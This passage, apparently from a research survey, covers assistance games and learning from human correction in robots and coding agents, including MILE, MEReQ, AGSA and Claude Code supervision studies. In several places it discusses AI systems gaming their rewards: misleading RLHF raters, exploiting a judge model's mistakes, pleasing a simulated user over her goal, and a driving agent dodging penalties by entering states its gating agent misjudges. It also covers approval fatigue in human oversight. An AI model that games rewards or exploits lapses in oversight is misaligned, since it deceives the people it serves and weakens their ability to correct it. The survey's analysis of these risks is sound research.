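Conversations also worsen the reward problem that made PPO fail. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) observes that learning is inefficient when users are unpredictable and the only score comes at the end of the conversation, so it divides that score into estimated rewards for each turn.

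Another approach requires no training. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that existing methods for assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals expressed in ordinary language. Their agent uses a language model to propose a small number of possible intentions and score how well each fits the conversation. The agent then simulates the user's likely reply to a question or a draft and estimates how much that reply would improve its next attempt.

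In the earlier example, where the agent is 70% sure that the manager wants a short report, guessing was worth 7.6 and knowing the answer 10. If asking her a question lowers the payoff by 1, asking is worth 9, so the agent should still ask before it writes a final draft. But if she can correct a wrong draft, which also lowers the payoff by 1, writing straight away is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, so the agent should write without asking.

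In tests on household tasks with simulated users, the agent satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it needed only about a fifth as many questions. However, the agent looks only one exchange ahead and can choose only among the intentions that the language model generates. If none of them is right, it may be confident in a wrong one. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) proposes detecting this in tests by recording both whether an assistant's answer was right and how sure the assistant was when it committed to that answer.

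### Assistance games and human ratings

Laidlaw and colleagues hope that assistance games will replace RLHF. RLHF can reward a model for misleading its raters. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the human wants, so misleading her doesn't increase it. For example, if a coding assistant's reward depends on tests that the user can't see, it can increase its reward by fixing bugs she would never notice. RLHF also usually compares single replies, which discourages clarifying questions, because a question looks like a poor answer if the conversation stops there.

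The Minecraft experiments don't test these claims. Laidlaw and colleagues left out RLHF because it was hard to apply to a two-player game, and because raters could hardly judge whether a step to the left was better than a step up. They note that SFT alone often comes close to RLHF in language models, but this doesn't show how RLHF would have done in their game.

The protection against deception also depends on having the true reward during training. In Minecraft, a formula computes this reward by comparing the building with the blueprint. For most conversations, another language model has to judge the result, and the assistant can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of the raters'. For this reason, Suh and colleagues used different judges for training and evaluation. A judge that knows the hidden goal should be harder to fool than a rater who sees only the answer, so using one is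 still an improvement, though a smaller one than the theory predicts.

Some researchers take the reward from the simulated user instead. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants trained this way met more checklist requirements than those trained with an outside judge, and training took much less computation. But if the reward reflects how the user reacts rather than whether the task is done, the assistant may again have a reason to please her at the expense of her goal.

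The objection to rating single replies is now a weaker argument for assistance games, because developers can reward whole conversations without adopting the rest of the framework. Zeng and colleagues train an assistant that can't see all of the user's requirements. They reward it for the user's success over several turns, with a penalty for the number of turns and the length of the messages. This is close to an assistance game with a fixed human, so the two approaches are becoming hard to tell apart.

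An assistant can also help without working out the user's whole goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to increase the user's *empowerment*, roughly her ability to affect what happens next. Such an assistant might write routine code and leave the decisions to her. In a user study, 78% of participants preferred it to a baseline assistant (p = 0.015), and they accepted its suggestions 31% more often. This approach suits a programmer who wants to stay in charge, but an assistant that leaves every uncertain choice to the user can't finish the roof while she works on another part of the house.

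## Measured results of repeated correction in robots and language agents

In most systems that learn from correction, the agent works, a person corrects it, and a training program adjusts the agent's policy before the next round. These systems don't solve an assistance game, which AssistanceZero tries to do. They keep the game's hidden goal but usually leave out the agent's belief over possible goals, so the agent can't plan around its own uncertainty.

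### Why a person takes over a robot

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models how a person supervising a robot decides when to take the controls. In the paper's example, a household robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. The person will probably take over if she expects the robot to hit the jar, but she is less likely to if the jar is plastic, because a mistake would do less harm. She has to decide before she sees the robot's next move, so she relies on her *mental model* of the robot, which is her prediction of what it will do.

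If a is the action she would take herself, the probability that she takes over is:

P(takes over | a) = Φ(Q(a) − Q she expects from the robot − c)

Q is the value of an action by her standards, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and −1 into 16%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her own action is worth 3, she expects the robot's to be worth 1, and c is 1. She then takes over 84% of the time. If the jar is plastic and she expects the robot's action to be worth 2.5, she takes over 31% of the time. If the jar is glass but the controller is across the room, so that c is 3, she takes over 16% of the time.

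The robot can't observe Q, but under the Boltzmann model, the difference in value between two actions determines how much more often she would choose one than the other. Korkmaz and Bıyık can therefore rewrite the formula in terms of her policy. They train one neural network to represent her policy and another to represent her mental model, and the two networks together predict when she takes over and what she does next. This means the periods when she leaves the robot alone also count as evidence. After training, the robot uses only the policy.

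Like CIRL, MILE includes a hidden reward and a human who anticipates what the robot will do. But in MILE the robot copies the human's policy without forming a belief about her reward, and MILE models her as taking over to complete the task, not to teach.

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE with simulated humans on a spacecraft-landing game and three robot-arm tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. The baselines included methods that imitate the human's actions during takeovers and one that treats each takeover as a penalty. After 15 episodes, MILE did best on two tasks and tied for best on the other two. But these tests favoured MILE because the simulated humans took over according to its formula.

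The tests with people are more informative. In one, a person supervised a robot arm learning to fit an octagonal block through the matching hole in a box, which its initial policy couldn't do. After 12 supervised attempts, in four rounds of three, the robot reached 80% success, while the imitation methods barely improved. In a separate study with ten people, the formula predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds did. But the formula is based only on the present moment, and people often wait to see whether a robot will recover by itself.

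### Learning only what differs

A robot that already does most of a job well shouldn't have to relearn all of it from corrections. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEReQ*, write the human's reward as a sum:

human's reward = r + θ_R · f_R

Here r is the reward that the robot's existing policy maximises, f_R is a list of features, and θ_R contains a weight for each feature on which the human and the robot differ. For example, a self-driving car may change lanes freely to make progress, while its passenger wants the same progress in the right-hand lane. The car only has to learn how much she cares about the lane. Repeated IRL also added a hidden reward to a task reward, but the agent knew the latter. MEReQ doesn't require r to be known, because the existing policy already reflects it.

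Each round has three steps:

1. The robot works while a person watches. She takes over when she dislikes what it does and hands back control when she is satisfied.
2. The training program compares the features of the stretches she controlled with those that the current policy produces in simulation, and adjusts θ_R to reduce the difference. If the car is in the right-hand lane 90% of the time when she drives and 40% in simulation, the weight on that lane rises.
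3. The program trains a new policy for the old reward plus the new difference.

MEReQ's rounds end when the human controls the robot for less than a set share of the time, such as 5%. MEReQ also treats the early part of each uninterrupted stretch as behaviour she approves of, but leaves out the part just before a takeover because that may have made her step in.

MEReQ is closer to CIRL than MILE is, because it models the human as Boltzmann-rational and infers a reward. But like the robot arm that learned from pushes, it keeps only one estimate of the reward weights.

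Chen and colleagues tested MEReQ on the highway task and on a robot arm that was supposed to push a wine bottle near the bottle's base. With simulated experts, MEReQ needed less expert control on average than five alternatives to bring the takeover rate down to 15%, 10% or 5%. With a real person, it reached the 5% rate with less human control than methods that inferred the whole reward, but this evidence is weaker because each method had only three trials.

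In the bottle simulation, the researchers had set the expert's reward themselves, so they could check how well each policy really did once the expert controlled the arm for no more than 10% of the time:

| Policy | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| The expert | −115.9 |
| MEReQ | −140.5 |
| Imitation of takeovers (HG-DAgger) | −157.5 |
| MEReQ without the approved stretches | −184.7 |
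| Whole reward, starting from the existing policy | −214.1 |
| Imitation with extra weight on takeovers (IWR) | −228.1 |
| Whole reward, starting from a random policy | −231.1 |

The rewards varied a lot from run to run, with standard deviations between 26 and 56. Even so, policies that met the same limit on takeovers differed greatly in how well they served the expert. The simulated expert decided when to take over by a simple rule, which probably missed some of what lowered the reward.

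### An agent that decides when to ask for help

MILE and MEReQ need someone to watch the robot all the time, and people get tired or react late. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan (2025) instead present AGSA, a system in which a *learning agent* does the task and a *gating agent* decides when to hand control to the human. At each handover, the human judges whether the request was justified, controls the task for a few steps, and says whether this went better than her previous turn.

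The gating agent uses these judgements to learn the long-term value of asking and of not asking in each situation. The learning agent loses 1 point for the action just before a handover and gets 0 for its other actions. It never imitates the human, because she may be a poor driver.

The researchers tested AGSA with college students in a driving simulator that was new to most of them, and added random delays and changes of speed to make their control less reliable. Each method had 20,000 steps of practice, and the table gives averages over three runs:

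| Method | Steps in which the person watched or drove | Safety violations in training | Success on new roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 40% |
| Person watches, and takeovers count as penalties (RLIF) | 20,000 | 63 | 19% |
| Person watches, and her actions count as better than the agent's (PVP) | 20,000 | 64 | 17% |
| Agent asks when it expects a poor result (BCVA) | 12,900 | 74 | 6% |
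| Agent asks when it predicts a takeover | 9,400 | 66 | 0% |
| Agent asks when it is uncertain (EnsembleDAgger) | 17,300 | 55 | 0% |

AGSA succeeded about twice as often as the best alternative and took less than half the human effort, although it still failed on most drives. Participants also found it less tiring, rating the concentration it required at 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.5 for PVP and 4.7 for RLIF.

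Asking when uncertain worked badly here. This need not contradict the theory of when to ask, which depends on uncertainty about what the human wants, because this method measures uncertainty about which action to take. Xue and colleagues point out that an agent can become confident in a dangerous place just because it has been there a few times.

AGSA keeps the assistance game's choice between acting and asking, but the person can no longer step in whenever she sees a problem. If the gating agent misses a danger, there is no takeover to learn from. The penalty also departs from the game, because the learning agent can avoid it by driving well or by getting into situations that the gating agent wrongly classifies as safe.

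### Eleven rounds of instructions

*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2023) shows how to measure an agent's learning when its users are learning too. The study used CerealBar, a game in which a leader and a follower collect sets of matching cards in a 3D world. A person led by typing instructions, and a neural network trained for the game followed them. As the agent moved, the leader could press a button to mark its behaviour as good or bad, or stop a hopeless attempt with a reboot. After each round of games, the researchers retrained the agent on all the data collected so far and deployed it again.

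It is hard to tell which action a button press refers to, so the training program allowed 0.2 seconds for the player's reaction. If an action had no feedback, the program gave it the reward of a later action up to eight steps ahead. The share of actions with a reward rose from 63% to 82%. In a shorter experiment, filling in rewards this way sped up learning slightly at first. Negative feedback mattered more. An agent trained without it reached 76.8% accuracy in the fourth round, compared with 81.0% for one trained with both positive and negative feedback.

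Over 11 rounds and 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions that the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Paid raters judged a sample of the instructions that the agent completed in each round. The researchers counted every rebooted instruction as a failure, so the accuracy figure depends partly on how often players gave up on an attempt. Players also corrected the agent less, with reboots falling from 15.2% to 8.7% of instructions and negative feedback from 10.1% to 4.7% of actions.

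Part of the gain could have come from players learning to give instructions that the agent could follow. The share of instructions that involved several cards did fall, from 6.5% to 3.7%. To measure the effect of players' adaptation, Suhr and Artzi deployed the first and last agents again at the same time, assigned players to them at random, and didn't tell players which one they had. The first agent, which hadn't changed, now carried out 70.4% of instructions correctly, 3.7 points more than at the start, and the last agent carried out 83.6%. So the players' adaptation accounted for about a fifth of the 16.9-point improvement, and the agent's learning for the rest.

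The study keeps the repeated exchange between an agent and a human who knows the goal, but each instruction sets a new goal. The agent used feedback from all players to learn how to follow instructions in general, and did not learn the preferences of any particular player. It also maximised only the immediate reward, so it had no incentive to choose actions that would help it learn.

Repeated correction can work even from a poor start, but the first users have to work with a weak agent. An agent that began with about a quarter of the usual number of demonstrations improved from 34.8% to 64.2% accuracy in five rounds, but players rated only 2% of its first-round games positively.

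### How often people interrupt coding agents

Coding agents now produce far larger records of the same cycle. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) divides the Copilot agent's work into an initial autonomous attempt and any number of later loops between human and agent.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how people supervise Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. But experienced users also more often let the agent run without approving any actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

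Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the people who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

An agent that took every interruption as evidence that it had the wrong goal would often be mistaken. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help. Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. These shares are approximate because Claude itself classified the reasons.

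Interruptions are also a small part of correction. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, often by correcting the agent after it had finished its turn. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. The sessions came from developers who chose to share their logs, as *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) notes, so they may not be typical. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is compatible with a low overall rate.

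People can correct an agent often and still miss important mistakes. In *SWE-chat*, users pushed back at about the same rate however much of the code the agent wrote. But a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines when the agent wrote all the code, compared with 0.15 when the human and agent both wrote code and 0.12 when the human worked alone. The projects may also have differed in other ways that affected these rates.

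Knowledge of the task seems to help people get better results from an agent with fewer check-ins. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, and one from an expert led to about 12. Novices reached verified success, with evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. However, a language model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct the agent, so the two ratings may not be independent.

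### What a falling intervention rate can mean

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. People may intervene less because the agent understands them better, they trust it too much, or they are paying less attention.

MILE's formula can be used to show how all three lead to the same rate. In the glass-jar example, the person's own action was worth 3, the robot's was worth 1, and taking over cost her 1 in effort. The last column gives the average value of the action that is finally taken, before subtracting her effort:

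| What has changed | Value of the robot's action | Value she expects | Time she spends watching | How often she takes over | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 | 100% | 84% | 2.7 |
| The robot has improved | 3 | 3 | 100% | 16% | 3.0 |
| She trusts it too much | 1 | 3 | 100% | 16% | 1.3 |
| She pays less attention | 1 | 1 | 19% | 16% | 1.3 |

Researchers can tell whether the robot has improved by measuring its results independently. To distinguish misplaced trust from inattention, they could ask the person supervising it to watch a random sample of steps. If she had been inattentive, she would take over on 84% of those steps, as she did at the start, but if she trusted the robot too much, she would still take over on only 16%.

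Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many of a coding agent's actions stop looking closely at what they approve. An agent that treated each of those approvals as evidence about the goal would become too confident.

The studies differ in which explanations they can rule out. Chen and colleagues could compare each policy with the expert's true reward, but only because they had chosen that reward. Suhr and Artzi's method works with real people, whose goals researchers can't look up. Suhr and Artzi's accuracy figures didn't depend on the players' feedback, except that reboots counted as failures. Redeploying the first agent showed how much the players had changed. If players had merely become less attentive, they would have corrected the old agent less, but the raters would still have found most of its mistakes.

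AGSA's low level of human involvement mostly reflects how often the gating agent asked for human help. Success on new roads is better evidence that the system learned to drive.

Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff also doubled over the same months, so inattention is unlikely to explain the whole decline. But without a blind comparison with the August version, it isn't clear how much of the change came from the agent and how much from people learning to use it.

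An agent that has clearly improved may only have become more skilled, without learning what a particular person wants. To test this, researchers could train one copy of the agent on a user's corrections and another on her colleague's, then have her work with both without telling her which is which. If she wants short reports and her colleague wants thorough ones, she should have to correct her own copy less, even though both write equally well.
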